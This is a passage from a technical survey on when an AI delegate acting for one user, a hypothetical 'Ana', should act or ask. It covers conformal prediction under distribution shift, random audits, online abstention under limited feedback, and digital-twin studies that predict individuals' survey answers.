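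*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) states that no method can guarantee coverage for arbitrary new distributions. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which extends abstention to agents that imitate a demonstrator, concludes that a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either an assumption about structure or a willingness to abstain in some cases.

New answers from Ana are the most reliable remedy. If the delegate has the date she changed jobs, it can calibrate only on her answers since then. After 19 of these, it has an ordinary 95% guarantee for the new job, provided nothing changes again. The old answers can still help train the predictor. In the meantime, the delegate can calibrate on other people's answers as if Ana were a new user, although people who have just changed jobs may not resemble the rest of the pool.

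### Forgetting old answers gradually

Often no single date marks the change. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let the designer fix a weight between 0 and 1 for each old answer in advance, usually with less weight for older ones. The new invitation has a weight of 1, again at infinity, and the method scales all the weights to add up to 1. Their theorem then holds for any data:

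loss of coverage ≤ sum over old answers of (weight × distance).

The distance for an old answer measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes if that answer's case and the new one swap places. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. For independent cases, it is at most twice the total variation distance between the old case's distribution and the new one's. If nothing has changed, every distance is 0 and the weights don't lower the guaranteed coverage.

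Small weights on old answers reduce the possible loss but leave a larger share of the weight at infinity. If all the old weights are 0, the loss is 0, but every set contains every option. A common compromise is to multiply the weight by a factor ρ for each step back in time. If ρ is 0.95, the latest answer has a weight of 0.95 and the one before it has a weight of 0.9025.

The table shows what we give up with this compromise, assuming independent cases and an unlimited supply of old answers. The slow-drift column assumes that the distance between an old case's distribution and today's grows by at most 0.001 with each step back.

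| Factor ρ | Highest stated coverage with informative sets | Largest loss under slow drift | New answers after a sudden change until the loss is at most 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 2 points | 29 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 4 points | 59 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 20 points | 299 |

With only 40 answers, ρ must be at least about 0.96 for a 95% set to exclude any option. If Ana changed jobs ten answers ago, answers from the old job still carry 55% of the weight, and the bound guarantees only 40% coverage instead of 95%. A delegate that discarded those answers would have to ask about everything until it had nine more, but it would keep the 95% guarantee. Reducing the weight of old answers gradually works well when circumstances drift, but after a sudden change with a known date it is better to discard the earlier answers.

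The bound describes the worst case, and results are often much better. Barber and colleagues tested the method on two and a half years of Australian electricity data with a target of 90%. Ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 85.2% of the time, and weighting with a ρ of 0.99 raised this to 89.0%. In a simulation with two sudden changes, weighting raised coverage from 83.5% to 88.4% but made the intervals wider. When the predictor also gave more weight to recent cases, coverage reached 90.6% with narrower intervals than the ordinary method's. These tests used thousands of cases, but Ana has only 40.

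A designer can't check the bound for Ana, because the distances depend on answers she hasn't given. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls it impractical to estimate total variation without knowing the distributions, and develops other ways to measure the loss of coverage using unlabelled cases. For a delegate, the unlabelled cases are new invitations, which look the same whether or not Ana has changed her mind. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives generally tighter bounds from the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, but someone still has to assume how large that gap is.

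### Adjusting after every answer

Adaptive conformal inference assumes nothing about how the user changes, but it needs her true answer after every decision. (Withholding that answer unless the delegate asks makes a different problem, which Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, address.) Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error level of the sets each time:

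new error level = old error level + γ × (target − miss).

Here "miss" is 1 if the set left out the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.05, a miss lowers the error level by 4.5 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger. A set that contains the answer raises the level by 0.5 points. If the level falls below zero, the set contains every option, so it can't miss and the level rises again.

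The error level therefore never moves far outside the range from 0 to 1, which forces the share of misses towards the target. After T decisions, the two differ by at most

(max(a, 1 − a) + γ) / (γT),

where a is the starting level. For a start at the 10% target and a step of 0.05, this is 0.95/(0.05T), or 19/T. After 100 decisions the bound is 19 percentage points, so up to 29% of the sets may have missed. After 1,000 decisions it is 1.9 points, so the share of misses is between 8.1% and 11.9%. If Ana gets ten invitations a week, 1,000 decisions take about two years.

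The bound is useful for one person because it holds with certainty for Ana's own sequence of invitations, whatever happens in her job, rather than on average over users or calibration samples. It still averages over time and over all the sets, including those that contain both replies.

A delegate can thus meet the bound while failing Ana in the weeks after a change. Suppose the error level is 10% when she starts the new job, the delegate is confidently wrong about status meetings, and she corrects each mistake. Its first three replies are wrong, which lowers the level to −3.5%. It then asks Ana about the next seven invitations, which brings the level back to zero. Another wrong reply leads to nine more questions, and the cycle repeats. Of the first 40 invitations, the delegate asks her about 34 and answers the other 6 wrongly. If its sets missed the right reply on 94 of the other 960 invitations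 in those two years, its overall miss rate is exactly 10%.

There can be more misses after an easy period, because the error level rises when prediction sets rarely miss. Starting from a level of 50%, the same calculation allows 14 misses in the next 40 invitations.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) discusses a related criticism by Bastani and colleagues that the method may hit its target only because sets that are too small cancel out sets that are too large. Gibbs and Candès's newer version runs several step sizes in parallel and favours those that have done well recently. They prove that it performs well within every stretch of a given length, though how well depends on how fast the best error level moves. It adapted well in tests on stock-market volatility and COVID-19 case counts.

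The stock-market tests in the 2021 paper used a step size of 0.005, which gives a bound of 181/T, and measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days. A few dozen answers are too few for the bound to give Ana a useful limit at either step size.

### Selective prediction under shift

A certified error rate may no longer hold when the user's circumstances change, because the threshold was set on old cases and stays fixed. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested selective classifiers on artificial shifts in the data and on cancer images from a different hospital system. As the shift grew, the classifiers became confidently wrong.

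Saeed and colleagues tested how changes in the data affect language models that choose from a list of options. They set a 10% limit on the error rate when acting, then introduced new subject areas, new mixes of right answers, requests that fitted none of the specific options, and altered lists. They ran 27 tests on each of two models, covering nine kinds of shifted data across three training runs.

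| Rule for acting | Smaller model: tests over the limit | Larger model: tests over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction set is a singleton | 14 of 27 | 9 of 27 |
| Certified threshold on the top option's probability | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Certified threshold on a learned risk score | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

The learned score also uses the number of options and the margin between the top two. Certification used the original data and two extra data sets from other subject areas. The fewest breaches, 3 and 2 of 27, came from certifying one threshold on the original data and another on the extra sets, then using the stricter. Saeed and colleagues noticed this only after the tests and treat it as a finding to confirm. They also stress that no guarantee is possible for shifts that the calibration data don't represent, so these counts show only what happened in the tests.

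Under some shifts, no threshold worked. On banking requests and financial news, 30% to 60% of the smaller model's decisions were wrong even among the 5% it was most confident about. When the researchers removed the right option from the list, the rule with the learned score held back in only 36% of cases with the smaller model and 17% with the larger. Ana's delegate would face the same problem if she now wanted to propose another time and it could only accept or decline.

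*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves what abstention can achieve when the new cases are completely arbitrary. An ordinary rejector has no protection here, because a kind of call it is confidently wrong about may grow from 1% of Ana's old invitations to half of the new ones. The paper's delegate-like system therefore looks at a batch of new cases, without the answers, before it decides which ones to act on.

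The algorithm first finds a rule that fits the old answers. It then looks for another rule that agrees with the first on almost all the old cases but disagrees on many of the new ones, and it rejects every case on which the two disagree. It repeats this until it finds no more such rules. Suppose Ana accepted every morning meeting in a job without clients. "Accept all morning meetings" and "accept all morning meetings except with clients" both fit her record, so if many invitations to morning meetings with clients arrive, the delegate asks about them.

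The guarantee limits the sum of two rates: wrong acts as a share of all new cases, and rejections as a share of cases like the old ones. It can't put a fixed limit on rejections among the new cases, because sometimes the system should reject nearly all of them. The limit shrinks roughly as √(d/n), where n is the number of answers and d measures the complexity of the family of rules. For a linear rule with five features, d is 6, so 40 answers give a limit of 0.39, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Reaching 0.05 would take about 2,400 answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this rate is unavoidable. They also assume that the right answer to each case stays the same, so the guarantee doesn't hold if Ana changes her mind about status meetings.

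### Learning to defer when the user's reliability changes

In learning to defer, the human's reliability can also change. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, describe the expert in the standard set-up as already trained and impossible to change. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the rejector the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers so it can predict fatigue and similar effects. They report better decisions than earlier methods in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) simulates experts who gradually trade areas of expertise or are sometimes unavailable. Its system changed which experts it consulted as their skills changed.

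For a delegate, a change in Ana's carefulness does less harm than a change in her wishes. If her slip rate rises from 4% to 10% in the first hectic weeks, the threshold for acting should fall from 91% to 85%. A delegate that keeps the old threshold asks some needless questions, each wasting at most 1.2 units. However, Mou and Wynn's method requires knowing when the expert was wrong, and Ana's taps alone don't show whether she slipped or changed her mind.

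### Guarantees and the changes that break them

"Holds" in the table means that the guarantee holds as long as its assumption does, with enough answers to make it informative.

| Guarantee | Assumption | Different invitations arrive | The mix of answers changes | Same invitation, different answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost from the cost rule | Accurate probability for each invitation | Holds | Broken unless the delegate adjusts its probabilities | Broken |
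| Average set coverage | Old and new cases are exchangeable | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Certified error rate when acting | Independent cases from one distribution | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Set coverage within categories chosen in advance | Exchangeable cases within each category | Holds if only the categories' shares change | Broken | Broken |
| Set coverage for each answer separately | Exchangeable cases within each answer | Broken | Holds | Broken |
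| Set coverage with weights for invitations | Known likelihood ratio, same answer probabilities | Holds | Broken | Broken |
| Set coverage with weights for answers | Known new mix, same invitations within each answer | Broken | Holds | Broken |
| Set coverage with less weight on older answers | A limit on how far cases have changed | Weaker, by at most the bound | Weaker, by at most the bound | Weaker, by at most the bound |
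| Long-run set coverage from adaptive conformal inference | True answer visible after every decision | Holds over the long run only | Holds over the long run only | Holds over the long run only |
| Few wrong acts on arbitrary new cases | A batch of new cases, and a fixed rule behind the answers | Holds | Holds if the rule is the same | Broken |
| Loss bounds for learning to defer | Same cases, choices and slip rates as in training | Broken | Broken | Broken |

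## When the delegate sees the right answer only if it asks

Adaptive conformal inference works however Ana's circumstances change, but it needs her true choice after every decision, and her delegate learns that choice only when it asks. The delegate's new calibration data therefore come from the invitations it was unsure about, which are not exchangeable with the ones it answers by itself.

Content moderation has the same gap. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models a platform where an algorithm chooses which posts people review. The other posts never get a human label, so the algorithm can learn only from posts it sent for review.

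### What the asked cases hide

Suppose Ana has stopped going to status meetings, and her delegate, which acts when its confidence is above 95%, hasn't noticed. The next 100 invitations turn out like this:

| Delegate's confidence | Invitations | What the delegate does | Wrong guesses | Does it see them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 60 | Acts | 9 | No |
| 90% to 95% | 20 | Asks | 1 | Yes |
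| Below 90% | 20 | Asks | 8 | Yes |

The delegate now refits its threshold on the 40 answers it received. Its guess was wrong in one of the 20 cases where its confidence was between 90% and 95%. That is within the 5% limit, so it lowers the threshold to 90%. But its guesses were wrong on 10 of the 80 invitations above 90%, or 12.5%. If all 60 confident replies had been right, the delegate would have received the same 40 answers, and the true error rate above 90% would have been 1 in 80. It can't distinguish these two situations by collecting more answers of the same kind.

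A conformal threshold refitted only on cases where the delegate asked can only stay the same or fall. With two possible replies, the delegate asks when its confidence is at or below the threshold, and the score of a wrong guess equals its confidence in that guess. No case it asked about can therefore score above the current threshold. Only confidently wrong replies could raise the threshold, and they never enter the data because the delegate acts on them without asking. A delegate that refits every month may end up acting on nearly every case.

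### Whether silence counts as a correct answer

The delegate could treat a reply as correct whenever Ana doesn't reverse it. This would give it a label for every act without extra work for her, but some labels would be wrong. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, study how such labels affect methods like adaptive conformal inference. Their bound on the gap between the actual and target miss rates includes the difference between the numbers of false alarms and unreported misses, divided by the number of rounds. If errors of one kind keep outnumbering errors of the other, this term doesn't shrink over time.

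The size of the bias depends on what share of the misses Ana reports, because the method settles where the rate of reported misses matches the target. If the target is 5% and she reports only half of the misses, another 5% go unnoticed, so the true miss rate is 10%. If she reports a third, it is 15%.

In the paper's example with photographs, the false reports went in both directions at random. Correct sets far outnumbered misses, so most false reports were false alarms, and the sets became too large. Silence can only hide misses, so it makes the sets too small. One of the paper's remedies discards reports that can't be true, such as a reported miss when the set contained every option. This doesn't help with silence, because the delegate acts when the set has one option, and that option may be right or wrong.

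Ana is also more likely to notice some mistakes than others. She can see an unwanted meeting in her calendar, but she may never hear of one the delegate wrongly declined, so the delegate would seem better at declining than it is. If Ana reverses 4 of 60 replies because they were wrong, the error rate is at least 6.7%, but it could be higher because she may have missed errors in the other 56.

### Asking at random and weighting the answers

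The standard remedy is a random audit, in which the delegate asks Ana about a fixed, randomly chosen share of the cases where it is confident enough to act. Each audited answer gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability of an audit. If the delegate audits one confident decision in ten, it audits about 6 of the 60 in the example, and each counts ten times. The 40 answers from uncertain cases count once each, because the delegate always asks in those cases. Together, the weighted answers represent all 100 invitations.

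The weighted estimate is right on average, but it can be far off in a small sample. With 9 wrong guesses among 60, six random audits have roughly a 38% chance of finding no error at all.

Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, turn random audits into a guarantee that holds at every moment, so the designer can check the result after each decision without a correction for repeated tests. For a fixed acting threshold and Ana's 5% limit, the method keeps an imaginary stake that starts at 1 and changes after each confident decision:

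new stake = old stake × (1 + bet × (0.05 − weight × error)).

The weight is 10 for an audited decision and 0 for any other. The error is 1 if the delegate's guess was wrong and 0 if it was right. If the true error rate is 5% or more, the stake can't grow on average, and it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the stake reaches 20, the delegate can claim an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence.

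With the largest bet the method allows, this takes 598 confident decisions without an audited error, and a single audited error loses the whole stake. Halving the bet means an audited error loses only half the stake, but the run without one must then last 1,194 decisions. The probability of an audit can vary from case to case as long as it has a lower limit, so the delegate can audit more often where it suspects errors. Xu and colleagues report that choosing these probabilities well required fewer labels than simple baselines did. They assume that cases are independent and come from one distribution, which would no longer hold if Ana's habits changed.

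A simpler count gives almost the same result. A 5% certificate needs 59 checks without an error, which takes about 590 confident decisions if the delegate audits one in ten. If Ana gets ten invitations a week and the delegate is confident about six of them, reaching 590 would take about 98 weeks.

| Share of confident decisions audited | Confident decisions for 59 audits | Weeks | Wrong replies sent, on average, before an audit finds an error |
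|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 10 | 0 |
| 50% | 118 | 20 | 1 |
| 25% | 236 | 39 | 3 |
| 10% | 590 | 98 | 9 |
| 5% | 1,180 | 197 | 19 |

The last column doesn't depend on the error rate. At an audit rate of 10%, the delegate has a one in ten chance of checking each wrong guess, so on average nine go out before it checks one. A low error rate only means that those nine take longer to accumulate.

Careless answers make the certificate harder to get. If Ana taps the wrong reply 4% of the time, even a perfect delegate has only a 9% chance of passing 59 checks in a row. The delegate can ask her to confirm any answer that contradicts its guess. This removes most false alarms, although a wrong guess will occasionally pass because her mistaken answer matches it.

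Since habits change, a designer may want to audit only recent decisions. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) does this with random label checks inside a moving window, and makes more checks when there are signs of a shift and the budget allows. It uses these checks to compute an upper limit on the current risk. Ana's delegate makes too few decisions for a short window to be useful. In ten weeks it makes 60 confident decisions, of which about six are audited. Even if all six are correct, the upper limit on the error rate is still about 39%.

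### Methods that assume nothing about how the user changes

Other methods give guarantees that hold for any sequence of cases, even if Ana changes her habits. These methods differ in what the delegate learns after each decision.

Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, assume that the system sees the right answer if and only if it abstains, which for the delegate means asking. Their algorithm starts with a finite list of rules, each of which assigns "accept", "decline" or "ask" to any invitation. One of them always gives "ask". If every rule still on the list gives "ask", the delegate asks. Otherwise it asks with a small probability p, and if it doesn't ask, it sends a reply that one of those rules gives. When the answer to one of these random questions shows that a rule would have been wrong, the algorithm deletes that rule.

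A bad rule therefore makes roughly 1/p mistakes, up to a logarithmic factor, before a random question shows that it is wrong. Asking more questions reduces mistakes, and Gangrade and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate of trade-off between the two. They compare the algorithm with the rule that asks least often among those on the list that never err. If Ana changes her mind about status meetings halfway through, that rule can't be one that always accepts them or always declines them.

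#### The delegate learns only whether its act was right

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, study a system that gets a thumbs up or down for each answer and no feedback when it abstains. They treat the choice of threshold as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of its pick. Their algorithm, ExAUL, chooses a threshold at random each time, with higher probability for those that have done well.

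ExAUL also reuses each rating. If the delegate acts at 90% confidence and Ana approves, every threshold below 90% would have led to the same reply and the same approval. If it abstains, every threshold above its confidence would also have led it to abstain. The algorithm can update all these thresholds at once, which makes a fine grid of thresholds practical. The theorem limits how far the delegate's error rate when it acts can exceed the target, even if an adversary picks each question after seeing the system's past behavior.

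The experiments used 15,000 to 60,000 rounds and 1,000 thresholds. In one set, GPT-5.4 answered a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions with a target error rate of 10%. With the questions in random order, 7.0% of its answers were wrong when a fifth of the questions were hard, and 13.8% were wrong when four fifths were hard, even after 60,000 questions. The error rate was about 5% to 7% on easy questions and 16% to 21% on hard ones whatever the mixture, so a user with mostly hard questions got an error rate above the target.

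#### The delegate sees the answer when its list contains it

Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, consider a system that offers a prediction set and sees the right answer only if the set contains it. This setting would fit an assistant that always shows Ana a list of meeting times, and she picks one or says that none works.

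Their algorithm also draws thresholds at random. If the list contains her choice, the system can tell which other thresholds would have included it. If the list omits her choice, every threshold that gives a shorter list would have omitted it too. The theorem limits the long-run share of lists that omit her choice, but not the error rate among lists with only one option.

Over 50,000 rounds on photographs, the algorithm's share of misses approached the 15% target, both when cases were independent and when the scoring function changed. A method that saw every answer produced smaller sets. On measurements of airfoil noise, the algorithm kept misses below the 10% target when the mix of cases changed, but its sets were larger than necessary. An earlier method that assumes independent cases became less reliable in that test.

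#### The delegate sees the answer with a fixed probability

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, adapt a method close to adaptive conformal inference to a robot whose human teacher doesn't always respond. If an answer arrives with a known probability p, the method divides the usual adjustment by p. At a probability of 10%, each answer moves the threshold ten times as far, to make up for the nine that didn't arrive. The share of misses then approaches the target on average over the random arrival of answers. (The paper states the bound without that condition, but by bad luck no answer might arrive for a long time.)

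On stock prices, the method kept coverage close to its 90% target when it saw only 10% of the answers, if the steps were not too large. In a robot test, when the human switched from wiping in a straight line to wiping in a zigzag, the robot's uncertainty rose and it asked for more help. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee concerns the long run, while real deployments are finite. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) adds prior knowledge to such a method and keeps its long-run coverage.

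Unlike random audits, spontaneous corrections don't have a known probability. Ana corrects the delegate mainly when it is wrong, so dividing by her average correction rate would bias the result.

Skalse and colleagues allow the system either to output a prediction set or to ask, never both, so it gets no feedback on any set it uses. Their algorithm asks at random with a fixed probability. Each answer shows how every candidate threshold would have done, and the algorithm weights it by 1 divided by the probability of asking. In the other rounds it draws a threshold, favouring those with small sets that contained the earlier answers. For T rounds and M thresholds, the expected coverage is at least

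β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3),

where the designer chooses β and the system asks in a share T^(−1/3) of the rounds. The formula counts every question as a miss. With ten thresholds, a β of 95% and 1,000 rounds, the system asks 10% of the time and the formula guarantees only 55% coverage. Skalse and colleagues also prove that a question rate that varies with the case can't improve this worst-case guarantee.

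The experiments tested the method on sorting prompts for a language model into one safe category and 13 kinds of risk. The method asked for the right category about 5% of the time. On 6,404 prompts rewritten to evade detection, with 64 thresholds and a β of 75%, its sets included the right category 72% of the time, although the formula guaranteed only 48%. The sets contained 3 of the 14 categories on average. Adaptive conformal inference, which received the right answer for every prompt, achieved the same coverage with somewhat smaller sets.

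### Online learning to defer

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* lets the available experts and their skills change while the system learns. After each decision, the system is told only whether the answer it used, its own or the chosen expert's, was right. The guarantee limits regret, the extra loss compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight. Over T decisions, total regret grows at most like T^(2/3), so average regret per decision shrinks like T^(−1/3), or like 1/√T if one action is almost always clearly best. Neither result limits the error rate when the system acts, because regret combines wrong acts with the penalty for asking.

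The algorithm also explores in a way that a delegate shouldn't. In round t it picks an action at random with probability t^(−1/3), or one half if that is smaller. Ana's delegate can accept, decline or ask. Over the first 1,000 invitations, about 150 actions would be random. About 100 of these would be replies, and half of those would be wrong. A delegate can explore by asking instead, at a loss to Ana of 1 unit rather than 20.

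The main test used 100,000 news articles, and Ana would need almost 200 years to receive that many invitations. The three experts were simulated, and they were highly accurate on the articles the system sent them.

Answers can also arrive late. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns when a language model should defer. Each deferred query joins a queue, and the system sees the answer only after an expert has handled it. If Ana answers the week's questions on Friday, her delegate has to use last week's threshold until then to decide when to ask.

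### Whether one user makes enough decisions

The next table applies the bounds to Ana's ten invitations a week and shows how many invitations must arrive before a bound comes within 5 percentage points of its target. The calculations assume ten thresholds or rules, a 5% target for errors or misses (zero for the method that deletes rules), and 95% confidence where a bound has a confidence level. They also assume that the delegate acts on 60% of invitations and asks random questions with a probability of 10%, except in the method of Skalse and colleagues, which sets its own rate. The last row gives the time needed for a 5% certificate.

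| Method | What the delegate must learn | What the bound limits | Invitations | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting rules (Gangrade and colleagues) | The answer when it asks | Wrong acts as a share of all cases | 108,000 | 207 |
| ExAUL (Lee and colleagues) | Whether each act was right | Error rate when acting | 93,000 | 179 |
| Lists (Yang and colleagues) | The answer if the list contains it | Share of sets that miss | More than 116,000 | More than 220 |
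| Random questions (Skalse and colleagues) | The answer when it asks | Average set coverage | 525,000 | 1,010 |
| Larger steps (Zhao and colleagues) | The answer with a known probability | Average share of sets that miss | 600 | 1.2 |
| 59 faultless audits | The answer when it asks | Error rate when acting | 983 | 1.9 |

The first four bounds are useless for one person. They may be very pessimistic, as the tests by Skalse and colleagues suggest, but if Ana counts on that, she is relying on test results and not on a guarantee. She can use the method of Zhao and colleagues, with a step size of 0.05, because it controls only the average share of misses and doesn't try to find a threshold that also keeps the sets small. Like the list method, it doesn't give her a 5% limit on wrong replies.

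The assumption that the delegate sees the answer only when it asks fits Ana's situation best. Gangrade and colleagues and Skalse and colleagues both make this assumption, but Skalse and colleagues leave out the answers that Ana's delegate also gets whenever its set contains both replies. ExAUL would need Ana to rate every reply, and if she has to read each one, the delegate doesn't save her much attention. The list method fits an assistant that never acts without her.

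The remaining option is random audits, which don't protect against arbitrary change but do provide a certificate that one user can obtain. If Ana's delegate asks her about every confident case at first, it can collect the 59 answers it needs in ten weeks instead of two years. It can then audit one decision in ten to detect a change in her habits. On average, nine wrong replies will go out before these audits find the first error.

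Nine permanent deletions could do far more harm than nine wrong replies to invitations. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study irreversible mistakes by an agent that learns only by asking a mentor. They prove that in the worst case an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. The agent can safely ask less over time if the mentor follows a fixed policy from a family simple enough to learn, and if what is safe in one case is probably safe in similar ones. A user who changes her mind doesn't follow a fixed policy, so a delegate should keep asking her before every act that she can't reverse.

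## Experiments that predict individual people's answers

The guarantees available for one user are weak, so much depends on how well a delegate predicts people in practice. Researchers can measure this by collecting a person's answers, hiding some from the predictor and comparing its guesses with the hidden answers. If the predictor also gives a confidence score for each guess, they can then calculate, for any confidence threshold, how often the delegate would act and how often it would be wrong when it did.

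### Digital twins that fill in surveys

*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (Chan, Di and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to having an assistant act for one person. The researchers built "digital twins" for 88 crowd workers, who answer online surveys for pay. Each twin was the language model GPT-4o, prompted to answer as one particular worker would. It answered a survey question when it was confident enough and otherwise left the question to the worker.

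Each worker first answered 25 questions about themselves, such as their age, education and political views. They then took three short surveys, with 52 questions in all, answered on a seven-point scale. After each survey, the model predicted the worker's answers to it, and the next prompt included the predictions and the real answers so that the model could learn from the differences. Finally, the model predicted the answers to 43 new questions. Its confidence in each prediction was the probability it gave to the number it chose, and the twin answered if this was above 75%.

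The workers then also answered the questions the twin had answered, and saw its answer to each only after giving their own. A delegate in use doesn't find out what the person would have chosen when it acts for them. The system also kept the model's guesses on the questions it left to the workers. The 88 workers each answered 43 questions, which gives 3,784 test answers.

| Questions | Share | Average confidence | Average error, in points |
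|---|---|---|---|
| Answered by the twin | 51.1% | 88.8% | 0.97 |
| Left to the worker | 48.9% | 51.0% | 1.47 |
| All | 100% | 70.4% | 1.22 |

The system's confidence was informative, since the guesses it withheld were off by half a point more on average than the ones it used. But withholding half of its guesses reduced the average error by only a fifth, from 1.22 points to 0.97.

These figures measure how far the twins' answers were from the right ones, but a delegate's user needs to know how often it is wrong. A guess can miss by at most 6 points, so an average error of 0.97 means that at least 16% of the twins' answers were wrong, and more unless every wrong answer missed by the full 6 points. If wrong answers missed by 2 points on average, 49% of the answers were wrong. The twins were overconfident even at the 16% minimum, because a confidence of 88.8% implies that only about 11% should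 be wrong. A one-point miss may do little harm in an opinion survey, but Ana's delegate can only accept or decline, so none of its errors can be near misses.

The comparison also lacks a baseline, such as the most common answer among the other workers. The model may have been most confident on questions that nearly everyone answers alike, and it could predict those answers accurately with little information about the person.

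#### The threshold and the choice of questions

Chan and colleagues chose the 75% threshold empirically, as roughly the point where the twin's answers were accurate and it still answered enough questions to be useful. Under Chow's rule, 75% is right if a wrong answer is four times as bad as asking a question. For Ana, the same rule would set the threshold at 95%. The paper describes no separate calibration data and sets no limit on the error rate, so the measured 0.97 is not guaranteed for the next worker or question.

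A guarantee for each worker would have been weak anyway. On average, a twin answered about 22 of its 43 questions. If 4 of those 22 answers were wrong (18%, close to the lowest rate consistent with the average error), the binomial upper bound on that twin's error rate would be 37% at 95% confidence.

The test questions came from the same six surveys as the learning questions, on race and the death penalty, crime, healthcare costs, human rights, terrorism and the growth of racial minorities. On each topic, the model had between 6 and 12 answers that the same worker had given a few minutes earlier, in a session that lasted 20 to 25 minutes in total. This is like predicting Ana's replies to Tuesday afternoon's invitations from her replies to the same senders that morning. The study therefore provides little evidence about unfamiliar questions, and it can't show whether a twin would still predict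 the same worker several months later. It also can't measure the harm a wrong act would do, because the model's wrong answers didn't affect the workers' lives.

#### How far the workers trusted their twins

After comparing the twin's answers with their own, 61.8% of the workers said that the two often or always matched, but only 5.7% would fully trust a twin to decide for them. Another 42.0% would trust it with some decisions but preferred to oversee it, 27.3% would trust it only with minor decisions, and 25.0% would not trust it with any. Even so, 48.9% said they would definitely or probably use such a system.

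The team also interviewed four social scientists who use crowd workers in their research. One wanted twins to be "95% accurate, for everyone, not 99% for some and 89% for others", which would require a guarantee for each user rather than an average one.

### How consistently people repeat their own answers

If Ana would answer the same invitation differently next month, a delegate can't match both answers. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of inconsistency in *Twin-2K-500*. In early 2025, 2,058 people in the United States answered 500 questions in three waves. In a fourth wave, they answered 88 of the questions again, two to four weeks after first seeing them. These 88 came from classic experiments on judgement and from a study that asked whether people would buy 40 products at given prices. The team then built twins of the participants from their remaining answers, mostly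 with the model GPT-4.1-mini, and had the twins predict the answers to the 88 questions.

People scored 81.7% against their own earlier answers, the twins scored 71.7% and random guessing scored 59.2%. These scores count matching answers only for yes-or-no questions. For other questions, the score is 1 minus the distance between the two answers as a fraction of the scale's range, so a guess two points off on a seven-point scale still scores 67%. By the same measure, the crowd workers' twins would score 84% on the questions they answered, although half of those answers may have been wrong.

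The partial credit also makes the twins look better. Toubia and colleagues report that the twins reached about 88% of people's own consistency on a retest, but random guessing would reach 72% by the same measure. The twins covered 56% of the distance between the random score and the retest score.

#### What inconsistency means for the lowest error rate

A delegate can still be wrong less than 18% of the time, even on yes-or-no questions, where the score is simply the rate of agreement. An example with two imaginary users, Ana and Ben, shows why.

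Suppose Ana has a usual answer to every kind of invitation and gives it 90% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of her answers to the same invitation agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. A delegate that always gives her usual answer is right 90% of the time, so it matches her answers more often than she matches her own earlier ones. But it can't get its error rate below 10% by choosing which invitations to answer, because every invitation is equally uncertain.

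Ben always gives the same answer to 64% of his invitations and is equally likely to accept or decline the other 36%. His answers also agree 82% of the time, with 64% coming from the first group and 18% from chance matches in the second. A delegate that recognises the first group can act on 64% of his invitations and never be wrong.

The retest score is the same for both users, but the lowest reachable error rate is 10% for one and zero for the other. That rate depends on how unevenly a person's inconsistency is spread over the cases, and on whether the delegate can tell which cases the person answers consistently. A designer could estimate the spread by repeating a few questions of each kind, which takes some of the user's attention. The Twin-2K-500 data are public, so researchers could also check whether the twins' errors fall mostly on the questions that people answer inconsistently.

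Both examples assume that nobody changes their mind for good. Part of the disagreement in the fourth wave may reflect real changes of view, and a gap of a few weeks is too short to show how much larger that part would be after a year. The repeated questions were also mostly about invented scenarios, and people may well answer more consistently about their own calendars than about a hypothetical lottery.

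### Typical answers and personal ones

The twins' mistakes were systematic. In one scenario, a flu kills 10% of those who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did, so at least 41% of the twins must have accepted it for someone who refused. In another experiment, every twin chose the safer of two lotteries, while people were much more divided.

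More computing power or a different prompt made little difference. Toubia and colleagues tried a dozen set-ups, including a larger model, summaries of each person and some fine-tuning, and all scored between 67.9% and 71.9%.

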